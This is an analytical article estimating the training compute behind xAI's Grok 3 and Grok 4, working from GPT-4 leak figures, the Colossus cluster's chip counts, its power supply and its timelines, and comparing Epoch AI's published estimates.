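# Grok 3 and Grok 4 as evidence on AI training compute after GPT-4

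## Training compute and where GPT-4 left it

Grok 3 and Grok 4 are large language models, AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Elon Musk founded their developer, xAI, with eleven researchers in March 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company released Grok 2 on August 14, 2024, Grok 3 on February 17, 2025 and Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, so all three are old by the standards of late 2026. They are still interesting because of how xAI trained them. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most leading developers have said little about how much computation they use to train a model. xAI never published full details either, but it advertised Colossus, its cluster of Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, and made public claims about the scale of its training, which outsiders can use to estimate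 the computation involved.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts through repeated multiplication and addition. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. (FLOP per second is a measure of speed.) Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 1e25 FLOP means 10 to the power 25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, gives the usual definition in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. This definition counts only the operations that train the final version of a system and excludes experiments and failed runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that a whole development project uses 1.2 to 4 times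 the compute of the final run.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more likely next time. After trillions of these corrections, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of problem-solving. A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a larger model or to train on more text, and the compute-optimal split is the one that gives the best result. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text than this split calls for, because the smaller model costs less to run. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset,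 Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) recommended doing so for any model that a company means to deploy.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. Each attempt is scored, and training makes the better-scoring kinds more likely. For GPT-4 the scores came from people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a stage that steers the model towards outputs that human labellers prefer. The reinforcement learning that matters for Grok uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result. According to xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), this training taught the reasoning version of Grok 3 to backtrack, correct its own errors, and reason for a few seconds to several minutes before answering. xAI's *Grok 4*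 (2025) describes much more training of this kind, using checkable problems from many fields beyond mathematics and coding. The company claims that it ran this stage "at pretraining scale".

### Two ways to estimate compute from outside

An outsider who knows the hardware can use this formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × training time

The manufacturer publishes a chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. An H100, the Nvidia chip used throughout the first phase of Colossus, does about 1e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful training arithmetic, always falls well short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because hardware failures force the run to restart from a saved copy. Epoch AI's *Estimation*,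 the documentation for the institute's model database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

For GPT-4 the inputs come from a leak. OpenAI has not confirmed them. Patel and Wong published their report in July 2023 for paying subscribers, and its details soon circulated in reposts. One of these, *GPT-4 Tokens*, has OpenAI using about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of 32 to 36 percent, a low figure that the repost blames partly on failures and restarts. The remaining input is the A100's peak speed. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, credit a cluster of 20,000 A100s with 6.28e18 FLOP per second, which makes 3.14e14 for each chip. With the middle of each range, the calculation runs:

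- 25,000 chips × 3.14e14 FLOP per second = 7.85e18 FLOP per second at peak
- 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.2 million seconds
- 7.85e18 × 8.2 million = 6.4e25 FLOP, if every chip had run at full speed throughout
- 6.4e25 × 0.34 = 2.2e25 FLOP

The low ends of the ranges give 1.95e25 FLOP and the high ends give 2.4e25. Epoch AI, also working from hardware and duration, estimates 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4.

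Utilisation is the weak point of this method. The programmer George Hotz, in *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), estimated 3e25 FLOP from the same 25,000 chips and about 90 days. His total requires a utilisation of about 49 percent, so the two estimates differ by about 40 percent despite nearly identical hardware figures.

The other method ignores the hardware and counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

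The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first processes the token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then runs backward through the network to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. Epoch AI estimates that this backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP per parameter, because each layer needs two sets of corrections, one for its own parameters and one to pass to the layer before it.

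"Active" matters because GPT-4, according to the leak, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised the leak as describing a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. It has 16 blocks ("experts") of about 111 billion parameters each. Two of them work on each token, which makes 222 billion active parameters before adding the parts of the network that every token passes through. Longport (2023), an investors' news feed that carried a translation of the leak, gives the total as about 280 billion active parameters. The translation misplaces a decimal point elsewhere, but this number fits the others. Training compute is then 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2e25 FLOP, the same as the hardware method gives. Using all 1.8 trillion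 parameters would give 1.4e26, more than six times too much.

The two methods agree to within a few percent, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both sets of inputs come from the same leak, and SemiAnalysis may well have derived one from the other. In July 2023 the leaked total was 2.15e25 FLOP on 25,000 chips. In June 2024 Patel and Nishball, at the same firm, gave the same total and duration but only about 20,000 chips, which would raise utilisation to around 42 percent. Since the total stayed the same while the chip count fell by a fifth, it was probably calculated from parameters and tokens. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, a category whose 90 percent confidence interval formally extends to a factor of 31 in either direction. The published guesses are much closer together than that, partly because of their shared origins.

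Neither formula applies directly to reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes roughly 6 more. A developer may generate many rollouts and train on only some of them, and chips often run less efficiently during generation than during training. To estimate the compute, an outsider would need to know the number and length of the rollouts, and developers rarely publish either.

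### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Companies and journalists also measure training runs in chip time or money, and neither converts to FLOP at a fixed rate. A GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, however much computation it does. According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 took about 57 million A100-hours to train. H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, a level that Patel and Nishball report for very large 16-bit runs, could have done the same arithmetic in about 15 million hours. Measured in GPU-hours, the A100 run would look nearly four times as large as the H100 run, although both used the same amount of compute. Comparing clusters by their number of chips also reveals little about compute unless the chip type, the utilisation and the length of the run are known.

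Dollar cost is a worse measure, because it depends on which expenses are counted. Cottier and colleagues count only electricity and the value the chips lose during the run (about 28 percent a year in their model), which puts GPT-4 at $40 million. Renting the chips at $1 an hour would have cost about $63 million, according to *GPT-4 Tokens*. Buying them cost around $800 million, Cottier and colleagues estimate. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, which starts from reports of OpenAI's total spending, estimates $500 million. The highest of these figures for GPT-4 is twenty times the lowest. Prices also vary. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.50 to $3 for an H100-hour, so the cost is uncertain by a factor of two even when the number of chip-hours is known.

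FLOP is the least bad of the three measures for studying what larger training runs achieve, because it does not change when chips get cheaper or faster. But it does not measure how well a developer used the computation, and two runs of 1e26 FLOP can produce models of quite different quality.

### Why the figures disappeared

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The commercial reason makes sense, because a competitor who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can skip a good deal of expensive experimentation. Patel and Wong did not believe the safety reason, and wrote that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because others could replicate it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index of how open AI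 developers are, still gave GPT-4 a zero on whether OpenAI had disclosed the size of its training data.

Some developers disclosed more than OpenAI did. Inflection reported the training compute of Inflection-2, and Meta released enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to calculate it. But these models used no more compute than GPT-4, or only a little more. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 1e25 FLOP, the largest whose compute was calculated from known parameters and data was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, then unfinished, at 5.2e25 FLOP. That is two and a half times GPT-4's compute, a small increase compared with OpenAI's earlier ones. Up to GPT-4, each numbered generation had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

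For many models from secretive developers, Epoch AI had to estimate training compute from test scores. It fitted a curve to models whose compute and scores are both known, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. In trials on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI used this method to arrive at its figure of 1.6e25 for both Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Such estimates can help a regulator who wants to know which models exceed a compute threshold, but they are useless for judging how compute affects performance, because they are themselves based on performance. Epoch AI tells users of its database to leave them out of any such analysis.

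Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Grok 2 and Grok 3 differently, using hardware, training time and public statements by xAI and Musk. It labelled both figures "high-precision": 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok 2 and 4.6e26 for Grok 3, more than twenty times GPT-4. No other model on the list was both that large and estimated independently of its test scores. A data centre is hard to hide, and once its owner has announced the number of chips and the opening date, the only unknowns in the hardware formula are the utilisation and the length of the training run. But the inputs still come largely from a company that gains from appearing big, and a cluster may not have been used for only one model.

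By late 2025, GPT-4's scale was no longer remarkable. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs in a month. In mid-2024, though, nobody outside the laboratories knew what a model well above that scale would be like. In June of that year, Patel and Nishball wrote that capabilities had roughly stood still since GPT-4 because no developer had yet put vastly more compute into a single model. If they were right, the first company to do so should have pulled clearly ahead.

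### How much compute, and what it bought

Testing that idea with Grok requires knowing how much compute xAI used, which depends on the number of chips, the days they ran and their utilisation. xAI's statements don't settle the amount. The company said it trained Grok 3 with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" but didn't name those models or say whether it was counting FLOP or chip-hours.

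Returns to scale are harder to measure across Grok models. The term means the gain in capability from multiplying training compute while everything else stays the same, and very little stayed the same between one Grok and the next. The data and training methods changed, as did the amount of computation the model may use while answering (test-time compute), which raises scores without further training. xAI says that it used more than ten times as much compute for Grok 4 as before and also made its training six times more compute-efficient. If both claims are true, the better scores do not show how much of the gain came from the extra compute.

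Even without new data or methods, more compute does not guarantee a better model. Patel and Nishball list three models, from Google, Nvidia and Meta, that used at least as much training compute as GPT-4 but did not surpass it, which they attribute to inferior architecture. So Grok 3's performance, good or bad, would not by itself show whether scaling still works, because other factors could explain it. The comparison also depends on the compute estimate. If Grok 3 used half as much compute as Epoch AI thinks, its test scores came from an elevenfold increase over GPT-4, not a twenty-two-fold one.

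## The Colossus cluster: what was built and when

Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in an industrial park in southwest Memphis. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI had heard that a data centre on this scale would take 24 months to build. Using an empty factory saved much of that time. The site already had a large water main (20 inches) and gas main (16 inches), according to the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW, 2025). Its 8-megawatt (MW) electricity connection was far too small, so xAI burned gas on the site to run its chips.

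A claim that a cluster has 100,000 chips can mean that the company has ordered them, has installed them, or can use them all for one training job. Only working chips add to a model's training compute. At Colossus, the gap between announcement and use ranged from weeks to months.

### The first 100,000 chips

Construction began around April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at the factory. That date comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a chronology compiled from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements.

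Musk switched on the first part of the cluster in July 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) described it as online with 100,000 H100s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out that the site didn't have enough electricity to run them all. He used satellite images to identify 14 gas generators on trailers, each able to supply 2.5 MW. Together with the grid connection, they brought the supply to 43 MW, which he thought would run about 32,000 chips if xAI limited their power use. All 100,000 would need about 155 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for August 11 is 25,000 chips.

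On September 2, Musk posted that xAI had brought the "100k H100 training cluster online" over the weekend and that the job had taken 122 days (Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*). That puts the start at the beginning of May, about a week after the road appeared, so the claim roughly matches the satellite record if "online" means installed. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and the network, repeated the 122-day figure and added that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. That training presumably used only a small part of the cluster.

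It is doubtful that all the chips were running in early September. The Information, a technology news site, cited two people who knew about xAI's chip order and the cluster's power capacity. They believed that fewer than half the chips were running, largely because of limits on power or networking equipment. Networking is difficult at this scale because each chip in a large training run does part of the calculation and the chips must keep exchanging results, so slow or broken connections hold up many chips. At the time, no company was known to have made 100,000 chips work as one computer.

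Semafor reported in late September, also from unnamed sources, that all 100,000 GPUs had run simultaneously for the first time. If so, the cluster took about 150 days to get working, rather than 122. That is still very fast, but it leaves over three weeks less for training Grok 3.

### The second 100,000, and 30,000 more

xAI says that it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Its own timeline makes this hard to date. The company counts 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to "full scale" in February 2025, but 122 and 92 add up to only 214. Perhaps work on the second half started two months after the first half was finished. Or perhaps xAI installed the chips by early December and needed until February to get them working.

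The outside evidence favours February as the date when the added chips were working. *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty expansion plans* (Mathews, 2025) still gave the size of the facility as 100,000 chips on January 7, 2025. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, the day xAI presented Grok 3 and reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips. That is the best figure for how many chips the cluster could use as one system at that point, and it is a quarter below the advertised total of 200,000. xAI's page on the project gives the total as 200,000 in one place and 180,000 in another.

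The type of chip also changed between plan and delivery. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood recorded a plan for 100,000 additional H200s, a newer version of the H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) concluded that xAI had probably installed a total of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Epoch AI counts the two chips as equal in arithmetic speed, although Hetzner called the H200 roughly twice as powerful. By Epoch AI's measure, the 200,000 chips had only twice the peak speed of the first 100,000, whatever the mix.

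By June 2025, the cluster was reported to include 30,000 GB200s, from Nvidia's next generation, bringing the total to 230,000 chips. Epoch AI counts the GB200s from July 22 and treats them as equivalent to 76,000 H100s. In September, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described the 230,000 chips as the largest fully operational cluster working as a single system, leaving aside Google, which trains across several sites. For the same week, Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 because satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the chillers before the replacement cooling towers were ready. Epoch AI restored the higher figure for November, but nobody outside xAI knows whether the company actually switched any chips off.

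### Which chips each model could use

xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 in early January 2025, according to Teslarati's account of the launch livestream. That leaves the first 100,000 H100s as the hardware for most or all of the run. Some of the second batch may have joined in December, but no dated evidence shows them working by then. They could certainly have contributed to the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining, and the whole 200,000 were available for months before Grok 4 came out on July 9. The GB200s are a marginal case. If they were running in June, xAI could have used them for the last weeks of Grok 4's training, whereas Epoch AI's date is about two weeks after the release.

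These dates set an upper limit on the compute for Grok 3's pretraining. At 1e15 FLOP per second each, 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 1e20. The limit then depends on when they all started working:

- from September 2 to early January, about 125 days: 1.1e27 FLOP
- from late September to early January, about 100 days: 8.6e26 FLOP

If the second 100,000 chips had worked throughout December, the first figure would rise by about a quarter. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the peak. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok 3 is below both limits, so the cluster was large enough. But a run of that size needs ordinary utilisation for nearly the whole autumn, and the later the cluster became fully usable, the less spare time there was.

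### Gas, grid and batteries

The chip counts can be checked against the cluster's electricity supply without relying on Musk's posts, because a utility has to plan for every large customer and justify its plans publicly, and turbines are visible from the air.

MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), the slides from the utility's public meeting in August 2024, lists 8 MW of immediate capacity, 50 MW by August 1, and a new 150 MW substation in 2025. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis, approved the larger supply in November 2024. The power probably arrived in the spring of 2025, although some histories of the cluster date the upgrade itself to November. Mathews reported in January that the first 150 MW was still not online and that xAI was using temporary generators. In a satellite image from March 6, 2025, Epoch AI saw a new substation that was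 "almost connected". By May 5 the utility was delivering 150 MW, with 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one.

xAI pretrained Grok 3 before the main grid connection existed. It had at most the planned 50 MW from the grid and generated the rest on site. Much is known about the turbines it used because xAI ran them without air permits, which led to a dispute. The Shelby County Health Department held that it regulates gas generators only if they stay in one place for more than 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, disagreed and published its own evidence. Aerial images from April 2025 showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, far more than the grid supplied. This capacity figure is the most useful evidence from the dispute for estimating compute, but rated capacity is the most a turbine can deliver, and some of the turbines may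 have been spares.

xAI also installed Tesla Megapacks, which are large batteries. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* gives them 150 MW, equal to the grid supply. It would be a mistake to add the two figures and conclude that the site had 300 MW. Batteries can deliver 150 MW for a while, but something else has to charge them. At Colossus they cover outages and, as R&D World reported, buffer surges in demand.

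### Do the chip counts fit the power?

Pilz and colleagues estimate a cluster's peak power demand like this:

peak power = number of chips × rated power of one chip × overhead for other hardware × overhead for the building

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The hardware overhead, which covers processors, network switches and storage, is a factor of 2.03, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia server. The building overhead covers cooling and losses in power conversion, and the paper uses 1.12 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. For Colossus this gives:

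- 100,000 chips × 700 W = 70 MW for the chips alone
- 70 MW × 2.03 = 142 MW with the other hardware
- 142 MW × 1.12 = 159 MW for the whole site
- for 200,000 chips in 2025, 140 MW × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 MW

Patel's figure of 155 MW for the first phase is almost the same. If the building were less efficient, with a factor of 1.2, the totals would be about 170 MW and 340 MW.

The table compares this peak demand with the supply on record at each stage. Demand in the last row is Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW for the computing equipment, plus 10 percent for the building. The supply figures in that row come from Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

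| Date | Chips claimed | Peak demand | Grid supply | Generation on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 100,000 | 159 MW | 8 MW | 35 MW |
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 159 MW | 8 MW, with 50 MW planned | no dated count |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 313 MW | new substation not yet connected | no dated count |
| April and May 2025 | 200,000 | 313 MW | 150 MW | 422 MW |
| 2026 | 230,000 | 374 MW | 300 MW | 198 MW |

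The check is most informative for July 2024. At 1.59 kilowatts per chip, 43 MW could supply 27,000 chips, about a quarter of the 100,000 that were supposedly online. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the following month. The check is less conclusive for September. If the utility had delivered its 50 MW and xAI had added no generators since July, the site could have powered about 53,000 chips, roughly what The Information's sources described. To run all 100,000 at peak, xAI needed at least 109 MW of generation on site, three times what Patel had counted. The company was certainly adding turbines that autumn, but without a count from those months, we can't use the power record to confirm or refute Semafor's report.

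By the spring of 2025, the turbines alone could have powered 200,000 chips, and together with the grid they could supply more power than that many chips needed.

The formula is approximate. It estimates the power a site would draw with every processor fully busy, and real consumption is lower. For the supercomputers where Pilz and colleagues had both figures, peak power averaged 1.5 times the power used during a standard benchmark. MLGW officials expected Colossus to use 150 MW in 2024, which is 6 percent below the calculated peak and so reasonably consistent with 100,000 chips. The hardware overhead is also uncertain because the paper applies the same factor to every type of chip, which it lists as a key limitation.

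Pilz and colleagues' figure for Colossus, about 300 MW in March 2025, doesn't confirm the calculation because it comes from the same calculation, and a footnote gives the unrounded number as 312 MW. xAI's requests to the utility, MLGW, provide better support. xAI asked for two successive supplies of 150 MW each, and the total is about what a company would request if it meant to run 200,000 of these chips. The requests are only evidence of what xAI intended, though. In January 2025 Doug McGowan, the utility's chief executive, said it was "uncertain" when or if the second supply would come online, and satellite images didn't show its substation connected until February 2026.

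### From chips to training runs

Power figures and satellite images can limit estimates of how many chips ran at Colossus, but they can't show what the chips were doing. A chip serving users, testing a small experimental model or repeating work after a crash draws power just as a chip training Grok 3 does. Colossus also did computing for the social network X and for other Musk companies.

For most developers this gap is large. Pilz and colleagues compared the biggest company-owned clusters of 2019 to 2025 with the biggest training runs of the same years, and found that the clusters consistently had about ten times the computing speed those runs required. Anyone who estimated a model's compute from the size of its developer's largest cluster would usually have greatly overestimated it. xAI may be an exception, because it was a young company with one giant cluster and a strong reason to use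 most of it for one model. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 depends on xAI having done something like this, which is a plausible guess.

The size of Colossus is fairly well established. Pilz and colleagues put its hardware cost at $7 billion and its peak performance at 2.0e20 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the highest of any system they knew of in March 2025. Their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a more secretive company could have had a larger system.

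### Colossus after Grok 4

xAI began a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, in March 2025, when it bought a warehouse of a million square feet. It is now much the larger of the two. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its computing equipment at 946 MW in August 2026, nearly three times that of the original site.

The original Colossus no longer trains Grok. On May 6, 2026, xAI's competitor Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX to use all of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using it by June 1. Anthropic put the capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, slightly fewer than the 230,000 in earlier reports. Because Anthropic is paying for the chips, it has good reason to care how many there are, so its figure is better evidence of the final chip count than any of Musk's posts. However, the figure dates from more than a year after xAI finished pretraining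 Grok 3.

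## How much compute Grok 3's pretraining used

xAI has never published a total for Grok 3. It has only said how many times more compute the model used than something else did. From these multiples, together with the chip count and the dates from Memphis, outsiders have arrived at estimates between about 3e26 and 4.6e26 FLOP. Epoch AI has published both of those numbers, in different places. A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the uncertainty about most recent models, but it decides whether Grok 3 had 14 times GPT-4's compute or 22 times.

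### What xAI said

Musk made his clearest statement before the launch, when he posted on X, "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." He didn't mention hardware in the post, but Shilov, who quotes it in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus and its 100,000 H100s.

At the launch livestream on February 17, 2025, xAI's researchers said they had trained Grok 3 with 10 to 15 times more computing power than Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). The Japan Times (2025) reported "more than 10 times" from the same event. Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, applied the figures to the hardware instead, reporting that Colossus was supposedly ten times more powerful than xAI's previous supercomputer and that Musk thought the real value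 might be closer to 15.

That is a different claim, because a machine 15 times as powerful gives a model 15 times the compute only if both training runs last equally long and use their chips equally well. Musk may have been counting chips. He also said in the livestream that xAI had trained Grok 2 on fewer than 8,000 GPUs, and 100,000 is more than 12.5 times as many. This would explain why he suggested a higher number than the one he had posted about six weeks earlier.

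In the written announcement, dated February 19, xAI applied the multiple of ten to unnamed "previous state-of-the-art models" instead. Grok 3 used 2.1e26 FLOP if xAI meant GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1e25, or 3.8e26 if it meant GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8e25 each. xAI presumably knew little more about OpenAI's training runs than other outsiders did, so the multiple is partly a guess. It may also cover more than pretraining, since the announcement described Grok 3 as still in training and xAI had by then been doing reinforcement learning on it.

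The claims that give Grok 3's compute as a multiple of Grok 2's are therefore more useful, because xAI knew both figures. They are still rounded, and xAI made them while advertising its cluster.

### The 200 million GPU-hours

The widely repeated figure of 200 million GPU-hours is best treated as an unconfirmed report rather than a claim by xAI. The day after the livestream, Buntz wrote that Grok 3 "reportedly consumed around 200 million GPU-hours" and cited Wikipedia. Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* presented the number as something the company had announced, but xAI's written announcement doesn't contain it. The figure can be traced back only to Wikipedia, which is not a first-hand source.

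Converting it to FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation. At 40 percent, the level that Patel and Nishball report for very large runs, the calculation is:

- 200 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 7.2e11 chip-seconds
- 7.2e11 × 1e15 FLOP per second = 7.2e26 FLOP at peak speed
- 7.2e26 × 0.4 = 2.9e26 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on the 40 percent figure, because Meta also trained it on H100s. Buntz lists about 31 million GPU-hours for it. Epoch AI calculated its training compute as 3.8e25 FLOP, using the size of the model and its training data rather than the GPU-hours. The two figures imply that Meta got 34 percent of the chips' peak speed over the hours it reports. At that rate, 200 million GPU-hours would produce 2.5e26 FLOP.

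The figure of 200 million GPU-hours may not be independent support for an estimate of about 3e26 FLOP. Divided among 100,000 chips, it comes to exactly 2,000 hours each (83 days), which is suspiciously round. Somebody may have multiplied the advertised size of the cluster by a guess at the length of the run, in which case the figure is just the hardware estimate in another unit.

### The case for 3e26

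The hardware estimate itself assumes that xAI used the first 100,000 H100s for three months, in 16-bit arithmetic:

- 100,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP per second = 1e20 FLOP per second
- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.8 million seconds
- 1e20 × 7.8 million = 7.8e26 FLOP at peak speed
- 7.8e26 × 0.4 = 3.1e26 FLOP

The main reason to leave the later chips out is timing. They can't have been in place before early December, about a month before pretraining ended, and in that month xAI would also have had to get them working and connect them to a run already in progress. xAI's announcement also suggests that the full 200,000-GPU cluster didn't train Grok 3, since it said the company was "preparing to train even larger models" on that cluster.

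*Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Grok 3's infrastructure as 200,000 H100s. That number may be right, since the cluster had reached roughly that advertised size by the launch and xAI could have used the extra chips for reinforcement learning. But it can't be used to calculate pretraining compute, because pretraining had ended six weeks before the launch.

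An estimate based on Grok 2 gives the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3.0e25 FLOP, which is consistent with a chart in the livestream that showed Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4. Ten times 3.0e25 is 3e26. This calculation uses no information about Colossus, so the agreement provides some support, although Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 also relies partly on statements by Musk and his company.

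Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, an essay written after Grok 3's launch, likewise puts the model's training compute at "around 3e26 FLOP". It presents this as the likely norm for a new generation of models trained on about 100,000 H100s each.

Even 3e26 may be too high. It assumes three months at ordinary efficiency on a new cluster of unprecedented size, so nearly everything had to work on the first serious attempt, and by the company's own account a good deal didn't. Buntz lists mismatched firmware, cabling problems and the occasional transistor flipped by a cosmic ray among the faults that xAI's engineers had to track down. Such faults waste time whether they stop the whole run or only slow it, which would lower either the 90 days of training or the 40 percent efficiency assumed in the estimate.

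### Epoch AI's higher figure

Epoch AI's list of large models puts Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP without giving the number of chips, the length of the run or the utilisation. The total still limits which combinations of these three values Epoch AI could have assumed.

At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take 53 days to do Epoch AI's figure of 4.6e26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. They would take 106 days at 50 percent utilisation, 133 days at 40 percent, and 177 days at 30 percent. About 125 days passed between September 2, when Musk declared the cluster online, and early January, so a run with average utilisation would fall slightly short of Epoch AI's figure. Reaching it would require 43 percent utilisation if every chip worked from the first day, or 53 percent if Semafor was right that the whole cluster first ran together in late September.

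Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, a figure it scaled up from what it knew about Grok 3's resources. Grok 3 should therefore have taken fewer hours. But even 246 million hours would produce the 4.6e26 FLOP estimated for Grok 3 only if the chips averaged 52 percent of their 16-bit peak, just above the 30 to 50 percent that Epoch AI considers typical. Epoch AI's total for Grok 4, which it gives as approximately 5e26 FLOP in a summary of its research, implies 56 percent. Epoch AI probably assumed either an unusually efficient run or some use of 8-bit numbers, unless the estimates come from inconsistent versions of the data.

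The claimed increase over Grok 2 may explain Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 FLOP better than the hardware does. That estimate is 15.3 times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2. Multiplying the Grok 2 figure by the livestream's "10 to 15 times" gives 3.0e26 to 4.5e26, which is almost exactly the range between Epoch AI's two published figures for Grok 3. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on which multiple one accepts. If Musk's 15 was a ratio of chips rather than compute, the higher estimate has less support.

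Epoch AI labels the estimate "high-precision". The documentation for its database has a similar grade, "Confident", for estimates with a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three. If the two labels mean the same thing, the interval for Grok 3 runs from 1.5e26 to 1.4e27, and its upper end exceeds the cluster's 16-bit limit of 1.1e27 for the whole period. Even "Confident" looks generous, because Epoch AI assigns it when utilisation is the only important unknown, and nobody outside the company knows the length of Grok 3's run either. The "high-precision" label does make sense relative to the rest of the list, where many of the estimates are rougher.

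### What it takes to get from 3e26 to 4.6e26

The first row of the table is the three-month calculation, and each later row changes only the assumptions listed in it. We calculated all the totals, and the last column uses Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4.

| Assumptions | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 90 days, 40 percent utilisation, 16-bit | 3.1e26 | 15 |
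| Utilisation of 30 percent | 2.3e26 | 11 |
| Utilisation of 50 percent | 3.9e26 | 19 |
| 125 days | 4.3e26 | 21 |
| 125 days, with half the chips idle for the first 30 | 3.8e26 | 18 |
| Another 100,000 chips for the last 30 days | 4.1e26 | 20 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 30 percent of its higher peak | 4.7e26 | 22 |
| 125 days at 50 percent utilisation | 5.4e26 | 26 |

Reaching 4.6e26 FLOP doesn't require an extreme value for any single assumption. Training at 45 percent utilisation for 118 days would also give that total, and no public information rules out that combination.

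The most important unknown is the length of the run, since pretraining has a reported end but no reported beginning. NVIDIA said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, which suggests an early start, but it didn't name the model. An early start would add little compute because so few chips were running. If xAI had pretrained Grok 3 throughout August on the 25,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks were working then, it would have added only 2.7e25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the total. The total depends mainly on how much of September and October the full cluster spent on Grok 3. The scenario with half the chips idle for a month is roughly what The Information's sources described, and it gives an estimate in the middle of the range.

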